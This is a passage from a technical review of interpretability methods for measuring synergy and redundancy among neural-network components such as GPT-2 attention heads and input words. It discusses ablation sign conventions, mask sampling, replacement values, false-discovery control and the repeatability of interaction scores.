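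The paper is also inconsistent about which pair is strongest. According to the appendix, it is induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3, whose synergy exceeds their redundancy by 0.193. But the average difference for the four pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head is 0.380, so at least one of those pairs must have a difference of 0.380 or more. The single pair of an induction head and a previous-token head also has a larger difference, 0.282.

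The 26-head results are less certain. At the speed of the first experiment, running all 67 million combinations once would take about half a year, so Aghilar and colleagues must have sampled, but they do not report how many combinations they ran. The scores also change considerably with the set of heads. For example, head 9.9's synergistic share rises from 0.586 to 2.560, partly because a larger set offers more contexts in which to find an extreme value. Neither set of scores describes how a head usually behaves.

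The ten-head outputs are enough to calculate interactions among three or more heads, including all 120 triples, without running the model again. But Aghilar and colleagues report only single heads and pairs, so whether this circuit has strong interactions among larger groups remains unknown.

### Why backup heads do not look redundant

The six backup name movers in the 26-head analysis have redundant shares of only 0.021 to 0.188, although a backup head should be a clear case of redundancy. For five of the six, the synergistic share is larger, and it reaches 0.759 for head 11.2. Aghilar and colleagues nevertheless state in their introduction that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs.

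A small invented function shows how this can happen. Suppose the model answers correctly (f = 1) if an S-inhibition head is on and at least one of two interchangeable name movers is on, and otherwise f is 0. One of the name movers is the backup. Its gains are:

| Other heads on | Gain from the backup |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Main name mover only | 0 |
| S-inhibition head only | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

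The backup is an exact copy of the main name mover, but its redundant share is 0 and its synergistic share is 1, because its smallest and standalone gains are both 0 and its largest gain is 1. The method defines redundancy as a loss relative to the standalone gain, which is 0 for a backup that depends on earlier heads.

The pair scores do show the overlap. With the S-inhibition head on, the interaction between the two name movers is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the pair has a redundancy of 1. The pair scores between GPT-2's main and backup name movers would therefore be the relevant test for overlap, but the table of role averages omits the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, discussed earlier, found the same circuit's backup heads by ablating the main name movers first.

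### Three bits that interact only together

The theoretical argument for Stochastic Hi-Fi rests on the three-way XOR, the function introduced earlier that outputs 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1. If all three bits are 1, f is 1 for the complete combination and 1/2 for every other one. The interactions are then:

- a pair with the third bit off: 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0
- a pair with the third bit on: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2
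- the triple: 1 − 3/2 + 3/2 − 1/2 = 1/2

The first line is each pair's Möbius coefficient. The average of the first two lines is the pair's Shapley interaction index, 1/4, which looks like a weak synergy. If the bits are 1, 1 and 0 instead, the index becomes −1/4, and a reader would conclude that the bits are redundant, although the function combines them the same way.

The natural reply is to score the triple as well, since its third-order coefficient measures the effect directly. This also weakens the theorem's statement that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair zero, because they do so only when they score triples too, and the triple's own score is then available. When they stop at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives 1/4 for the input with three 1s.

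Stochastic Hi-Fi gives each bit unique and redundant shares of 0 and a synergistic share of 1/2. These shares correctly identify synergy whatever the three bits are, but they don't show that the synergy requires all three, because the bits of a two-way XOR would have the same shares. The third-order coefficient does distinguish the two functions.

The sign is also consistent partly because of the choice of output. Stochastic Hi-Fi measures the squared error, which is 0 when all three bits are on and 1/2 otherwise. If f is minus this error, then for every input the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4, and the triple's coefficient is +1/2. Measuring correctness instead of the raw output is therefore enough to keep the sign from changing, without splitting the score into three shares.

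Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to this function. They expect the same problem in functions that have effects only among three or more components, and they leave other functions to separate analysis.

In experiments on small networks trained on the three-way XOR, they report scores 411 times as large as those of the Shapley interaction index. According to the theorem, the ratio should be only 2, since their score is 1/2 and the index is 1/4. They may have averaged the index over different inputs, so that values of 1/4 and −1/4 cancelled. In that case, the factor of 411 would mostly reflect the averaging rather than the size of the index for a single input.

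### Redundancy in one paper is synergy in another

The pair scores in Stochastic Hi-Fi follow the same sign convention as the definition based on f, so a positive interaction is a synergy. Studies that define interactions in terms of damage often use the opposite sign.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, came from a top quark. They ablated pairs of attention heads and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell for top-quark jets. When ablating both heads lowered confidence by less than the sum of the drops from ablating each alone, they labelled the pair redundant.

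Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, used the same convention for language models trained on medical questions. They ablated attention heads together with a set of important neurons from the models' other layers, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell. The effect was largest in AlphaMed-8B.

| Components ablated | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage | Label in the paper | Interaction in f |
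|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet model, heads L0H1 and L0H2 | 2.244 | 0.732 | Redundancy | +1.512 |
| Jet model, heads L0H1 and L1H3 | 3.011 | 2.570 | Redundancy | +0.441 |
| AlphaMed-8B, heads and neurons | 7.628 | 5.822 | Redundancy | +1.806 |

By the sign identity derived earlier, all three are synergies in f. The label "redundancy" has some basis, because the damages overlap, as they do in a chain, but overlapping damage is different from overlapping function. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the pattern arises because when one head is off, the other partly compensates. But compensation would produce the opposite pattern, in which the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, as it does with backup parts.

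A chain also fits other evidence about the jet model. Rai and Ganguly describe L0H1, a first-layer head, as a source of information and L1H3, a second-layer head, as a relay. They found that restoring L0H1's normal output in a corrupted run changed L1H3's output more than restoring L0H2's did. An induction head and an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 have a similar relationship, which Aghilar and colleagues call synergy.

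The first row of the table may also contain a measurement error. The sums that Rai and Ganguly report for different pairs let us work out the damage from each head alone, which is about 1.512 for L0H1 and about 0.732 for L0H2. The joint damage reported for these two heads exactly equals the damage from L0H2 alone. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, the joint damage equals the damage from one of the heads. This could occur by chance or in a very special kind of circuit, but it would also happen if the code had switched off only one of the two heads. The pairs from different layers do not have this problem, so L0H1 and L1H3 are a safer example.

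Shreyas and colleagues made a single measurement for AlphaMed-8B and did not estimate its uncertainty. They did not interpret the differences for the other five models, which were at most 0.36 in either direction. The example therefore does more to confirm the convention than to establish anything about medical models.

A paper needs to give more than a label to avoid the confusion. It can report either the output for all four states of a pair, or the joint damage and the sum of the separate damages, clearly identified as damages.

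### Synergy measured without switching anything off

Ablating every pair of heads in a large model takes hundreds of thousands of runs, so it would be useful to estimate synergy from the model's normal activity instead. Information theory offers a way to do this. It defines synergy as information that two variables provide only together, and redundancy as information that either provides alone.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied a version called integrated information decomposition, which follows two variables over time. They had each model answer ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K and recorded the size of every head's output at each generated token. For a pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two sizes at one token give about the two sizes at the next, and divided this information into 16 parts.

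They use two of the parts as scores for each pair of heads. The composition score is the information that is available only from both heads together and remains so at the next token. The preservation score is the information that both heads share and continue to share. They average each head's scores across its pairings with all the other heads, then rank the heads by the difference between their composition and preservation averages. In Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the highest-ranked heads were concentrated in the middle layers.

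The method needs only ten generated answers, regardless of the number of pairs. But two heads can get a positive composition score without combining any information. Suppose the outputs of two heads vary independently, and each head's current output provides 0.1 bits of information about its own next output and none about the other's. The formulas that Zhang and colleagues use give this pair a composition score of 0.2 bits and a preservation score of 0, even though neither head affects the other.

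The result comes from how the formulas define shared information. When two heads each provide some information about a target, the formulas count the smaller amount as shared, even if the heads provide different information. Here the target is the next state of both heads, and each head provides 0.1 bits about it, so the formulas count 0.1 bits as shared. The 16 parts of the decomposition must still add up to 0.2 bits, which makes four of them negative and puts 0.2 bits into the composition score. A high score may therefore identify heads whose activity changes slowly and independently of other heads.

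Zhang and colleagues did check the ranking with ablation. They removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT, another language model, in three orders and measured accuracy on GSM8K after each step. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads ranked highest for composition, more slowly in random order, and most slowly when they started with those ranked highest for preservation.

This is good evidence that the ranking is related to which heads matter, but it does not test interactions. Zhang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively by their average scores and never compared the damage from removing a pair with the damage from removing each head alone. A ranking of individually important heads would produce the same three curves. Layer position could also explain part of the difference. If composition heads are mostly in the middle layers and removing middle-layer heads generally does more harm,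 a random order drawn from nearly all layers is too easy a comparison. Random heads from the same layers would be fairer.

Even with better formulas, observing activity would not always reveal how heads interact. Suppose two heads are active on exactly the same texts. The model might need both of them, as in an AND, or just either one, as in an OR. The recorded activity would be identical in both cases, but the interaction in f is +1 for the AND and −1 for the OR. Distinguishing the two cases requires switching off one head while the other stays on.

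Aghilar and colleagues write in their introduction that they prove observation can't separate synergy from redundancy without intervention. None of their theorems addresses this claim, but the example of the two heads shows that it is sometimes true. When the heads do vary separately in normal use, observation can provide some evidence about how they combine, although a third part of the network may be driving both the heads and the output. Scores from normal activity could still help in choosing which pairs to ablate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only pairs and may miss interactions among larger groups.

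## Tests of whether the interactions found are real

The experiments described so far check interactions with four kinds of test, and each kind measures something different.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How well the surrogate predicts outputs on new masks | Whether any particular interaction is correct |
| Removal | How much the output changes when the chosen group is missing | Whether the group matters because of interactions or because its members are strong individually |
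| Human labels | Whether the interactions involve parts that people consider relevant | Whether the model relies on the same parts as people do |
| Ground truth | The error in the interaction scores themselves | How large the error is for networks too big for exact calculation |

SPEX's comparison with marked HotpotQA sentences is a human-label test, and ProxySHAP's benchmark is the main ground-truth test.

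A method can do well on one test and badly on another. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, using the same number of words each time. The models, BERT and BART, classified whether one text supported or contradicted another. Removing the words with the highest single scores changed the models' answers most often. But keeping only the words in the top phrase pairs preserved the answers best, and both kinds of pairs matched human annotations more closely than single words did.

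### Masks that leave out half the text

If a random mask keeps each of 400 words with a 50 per cent chance, it keeps 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The intact text, which has all 400 words, is 20 standard deviations above that average. Even the fullest of 10,000 masks would keep only about 240 words.

A high R² on such masks shows that the surrogate predicts how the model responds to texts with about half their words missing. It is also evidence for the surrogate's Banzhaf interactions as a whole, since these average over the same masks. But it is weak evidence about how the model responds to the original text. For example, suppose the output rises by 1 only if ten particular words are all present. Only about 10 of 10,000 masks keep all ten, so this effect has a variance of about 0.001. If the total variance is 1, a surrogate that misses the effect loses only 0.001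 of R². Yet removing any one of the ten words from the intact text lowers the output by 1, which is one standard deviation.

Sampling evenly over subset sizes makes such effects easier to see. The experimenter picks a number from 0 to 400, each equally likely, and keeps that many words, chosen at random. One mask in 11 now keeps all ten words, and the variance of their effect rises to 0.083. Thies and colleagues assume this sampling scheme in their variance theorem, and it matches the weights of the Shapley interaction index.

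However, a high R² on these masks is informative only if it clearly exceeds the R² of a surrogate that just counts the remaining words. Nearly full and nearly empty masks are common, so any two words are now both kept or both removed two thirds of the time instead of half. If the output simply rises with the amount of text, the counting surrogate can score well without identifying any interaction.

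Sampling all mask sizes equally also leaves few masks close to the intact text. Of 10,000 masks, only about 25 remove exactly two words, although there are 79,800 possible pairs. The best remedy is to test the strongest candidate pairs directly. Checking 50 pairs in the intact text takes at most 151 runs: one with nothing removed, 100 with one word removed, and 50 with two. These runs show whether each pair interacts in the text that the user wants to understand. A result that differs from the Banzhaf score isn't necessarily an error, because an interaction can depend on which other words are present.

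In the earlier experiments, surrogates carried over well to nearly complete inputs for the CIFAR-10 datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, but some surrogates in the arithmetic experiments by Heidari and colleagues did not.

### What replaces a missing word

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to treat a component as absent: replacing its value with a fixed one, with one drawn from other inputs, or with one drawn to fit the components still present. The last two agree only when the components are statistically independent, and the difference between them can produce an apparent interaction that the model does not have.

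Suppose two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. Consider an example where both are 1. If removed inputs are replaced with values drawn independently from other examples, the average output is 1/2 with neither input kept, 1 with only the first kept, 1/2 with only the second kept, and 1 with both kept. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. If the replacement must instead be consistent with the input that is kept, either input determines the other, so the output is 1 whenever at least one is kept. The interaction becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, which reflects the correlation in the data, since the model ignores the second input. Drawing values independently avoids this problem but can produce combinations that the model was never given.

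Aghilar and colleagues tested how much their three shares depend on the choice of replacement values. They compared random zeros and ones with values resampled from the data, on three small synthetic datasets with five seeds each. The mean absolute change was 0.023 for the unique share, 0.098 for the redundant share and 0.105 for the synergistic share. On the dataset with eight continuous features, the redundant and synergistic shares changed by 0.184 and 0.190. The averages are lower partly because the three-way XOR dataset consists of fair coin tosses, so its two replacements have almost the same distribution. They did not repeat this test on GPT-2, where they replaced heads only with averages.

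For language models, the choice of replacement can matter much more. *OmniTrace* (2026), a method for tracing a model's answer to its sources, replaced random text passages with an average of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token whichever passage was hidden, so the probability of each token typically fell by a factor of about 5.5. With blank tokens, the drop was only 0.03 nats per token. For video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

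Damage of this kind could look like an interaction. If hiding either of two passages alone did 1.70 nats of damage, and hiding both did no more, the pair would have an apparent synergy of 0 + 1.70 + 1.70 − 1.70 = 1.70 nats, even if the answer depended on neither passage.

Mask tokens are no safer by default. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, never learn to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information. It instead uses a model trained to fill in masked text, which learns to treat the mask token this way. But *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that adding extra mask tokens to the input can make even such models perform worse. Extra masks lowered the performance of LLaDA by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the instruction-tuned version, while extra dots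 lowered it by up to 3 and 10. For another model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its methods kept their ranking relative to the alternatives on LLaMA and Qwen models when its removal benchmark used padding tokens instead of zeros. However, a stable ranking of methods doesn't mean that the scores of individual words are stable. None of these language-model tests measures interactions, so it remains largely unknown how much an interaction between words depends on what replaces the removed words.

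One practical test is to repeat the search with a second replacement for the masked words and keep the interactions that appear both times. Replacements drawn from real text are more natural, but they add content of their own, so each mask needs several draws. With 50 draws per mask, 10,000 masks take 500,000 runs. Once a method has singled out a few words, rewriting the input takes fewer runs. Butler and colleagues did this by replacing the four words singled out in the trolley problem with synonyms.

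### False discoveries among half a million pairs

There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 components. If each pair that doesn't interact has a 1 per cent chance of looking as if it does, a search will flag about 5,000 pairs by mistake. Even if 100 pairs really interact and the search finds them all, 98 per cent of the pairs it flags won't interact. For triples, the same error rate gives about 1.7 million false discoveries.

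A stricter threshold can limit false discoveries when each score has a known standard error. If errors are normally distributed, a 1 per cent false-positive rate for each pair corresponds to a threshold of 2.6 standard errors. Keeping the chance of even one false discovery among all pairs below 5 per cent requires about 5.3. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, detecting an interaction of the same size at the stricter threshold takes about four times as many runs. *iLOCO* (2025) provides confidence intervals for feature interactions, but describes testing pairs and larger sets as a major challenge when there are many features. Surrogates such as boosted trees don't provide a standard error for each interaction.

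Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, present a method called Diamond. It creates a dummy copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same statistical relationship to the other features but no information about the outcome. They train the model on the real features and the knockoffs together. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be false, so the number of high-scoring pairs that include a knockoff indicates how many high-scoring pairs of real features are likely to be false too.

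In tests on ten synthetic functions with 30 features, only ten of which affected the output, Diamond kept the expected share of false discoveries below its target of 20 per cent for every type of model. Each test was repeated 20 times. Two standard corrections applied to permutation tests did not meet the target, and neither did Diamond when it used existing pair scores unchanged. Those scores partly reflect the separate effects of the two features, so pairs of real features scored higher than pairs with knockoffs even when the real features didn't interact.

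Diamond requires training a new model, so it can't audit an existing language model directly. But for methods that use random masks, a similar control would need no extra runs of the model. An experimenter could add 400 imaginary words to the table of masks for a 400-word text, switch them on and off at random, and fit the surrogate as usual. The imaginary words can't affect the output, so every interaction that includes one is false. There are about three times as many pairs with an imaginary word as pairs of real words, so finding 30 interactions among the former would suggest that about ten of those found between real words are also false. The true number could be higher, because words with strong effects of their own may appear in more false interactions.

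### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper collects similar results from AI research, where feature attribution, circuit discovery and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

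Its remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1).

Comparing a trained network with 20 random ones can give a p-value as low as 0.048. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Some information about the words probably survives even random layers. For identifying parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random networks.

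The random-network control needs careful interpretation when applied to interaction methods, which the paper does not test. A random network is still a function whose inputs can interact, so finding interactions in it does not mean the method is wrong. The comparison shows whether the interactions in the trained network are stronger than those the architecture produces without training.

Shuffling is a better check for noise. The experimenter randomly reassigns the recorded outputs to the masks, fits the surrogate again and notes the largest interaction. If the original interaction exceeds the largest one from each of 20 shuffles, its p-value is 0.048, which accounts for the search through all the candidates. Shuffling the raw outputs also destroys the effects of single components, so shuffling only the part of the outputs that a surrogate without interactions fails to predict is better.

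*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting how results vary across seeds and datasets, and checking whether other explanations fit equally well. In its example, the output is the OR of two internal copies of the input. Circuits with only the first copy, only the second, or both all reproduce the normal behaviour. Testing all four on/off combinations of the two copies removes this ambiguity, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations would separate the competing explanations.

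### Held-out masks for single interactions

Testing a surrogate's predictions on unseen masks can show that it has mostly fitted noise, but false interactions may lower its R² very little. Suppose the output has a variance of 1 and a surrogate with 200 coefficients has an R² of 0.90. If 50 of those coefficients belong to pairs that don't interact, and each is 0.02 in size (which would look like a Banzhaf interaction of 0.08), together they lower R² by only 50 × 0.02² = 0.02. A quarter of the reported interactions would be false, and correcting them would raise R² only to 0.92.

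The experimenter can also use the same test masks to check each coefficient separately. For each mask, the experimenter multiplies the surrogate's error by the parity pattern of the coefficient's set. With uniformly random masks, the average of these products estimates how far the coefficient is from its true value. At an R² of 0.90, the typical error is about 0.32, so 10,000 masks give a standard error of 0.003. A false coefficient of 0.02 would be easy to detect, even after a correction for testing 200 coefficients. With 1,000 masks, the standard error is 0.01, which is too large to detect it reliably.

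Kang and colleagues ran 10,000 test masks per input, so they could have made this check without further runs. The check applies only to interactions that the surrogate contains, and it can't correct for unnatural masks or a poor replacement. Tests that score pruned networks on real questions have another source of noise, the limited number of questions, which was 111 in the attention-head experiment.

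### Repeating the search

The largest study of repeatability, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined changes to the prompt. It measured interactions among the words of multiple-choice questions in 50 language models, using five prompt templates per question that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When comparing two templates, it kept the interactions that exceeded about a tenth of the largest interaction under at least one of them.

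When changing the template altered the model's answer, about half of these interactions reversed sign. Only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept the same sign and stayed between half and double their original size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and with prompts that included worked examples, but the improvement was mainly in interactions among few words. Tests with paraphrased and reordered instructions led to the same conclusions.

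Qin and colleagues infer that language models represent complex patterns in an unstable way. Some of the instability may instead come from their measure, which is built on Möbius coefficients. These amplify noise more at higher orders, so high-order interactions would be the least stable even if the model treated all patterns alike. For a question with 13 words, independent random shifts in the outputs with standard deviation σ would typically change a pair's Möbius coefficient by 2σ but its Banzhaf interaction by only 0.04σ. Real shifts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they are a reason to repeat the study with averaged indices such as the Banzhaf interaction.

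They also divide the effects into AND and OR interactions, which gives twice as many scores as there are outputs. The outputs alone can't determine this division, so the rule used to choose it may add to the instability.

Averaging over inputs seems to make scores more stable. Aghilar and colleagues tested GPT-2 on five sets of sentences, and all but two of the scores for single heads had a standard deviation of at most 0.03 across the sets. Rankings of roles also correlated above 0.9 when they left out a head or substituted others with the same role. The contrast with Qin and colleagues is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of components.

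Far less evidence exists on whether new random masks lead to the same interactions. The main accuracy tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX measure prediction, not how many interactions a second search would recover. A simple check is to divide the recorded runs into two halves, fit a surrogate to each, and compare the 50 strongest pairs. A 400-word text has 79,800 pairs, so two unrelated lists of 50 would share 0.03 pairs on average, and even a few shared pairs would be good evidence against pure noise. Agreement does not rule out errors that both halves share, such as interactions that greedy trees tend to miss.

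### Explanations that people can use

Few studies test whether interactions help people understand or predict a model. Sun and colleagues used a second model in place of a person, training it to predict the answers of BERT or BART with explanations added to its input. Explanations made of pairs of phrases helped it more than those made of single words or word pairs. This is only indirect evidence that interactions are useful to people, because a trained model can learn to use patterns that a person would find confusing.

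*EUCA* (2021) interviewed about 30 people, showing them mock-ups of explanations for AI predictions, such as a person's risk of diabetes. Everyone understood bar charts with one score per feature, but only a few correctly read a heatmap of an interaction between two features. Interactions among more features are even harder to display, and *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for better visualisations and more advanced user studies.

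With the bar charts, some participants assumed that the features acted independently. One planned to focus on blood sugar and pay less attention to calories because blood sugar had the higher score, without considering that the two might interact. Another participant wanted the system to point out only the pairs with a significant interaction, which would require reliable control of false discoveries.
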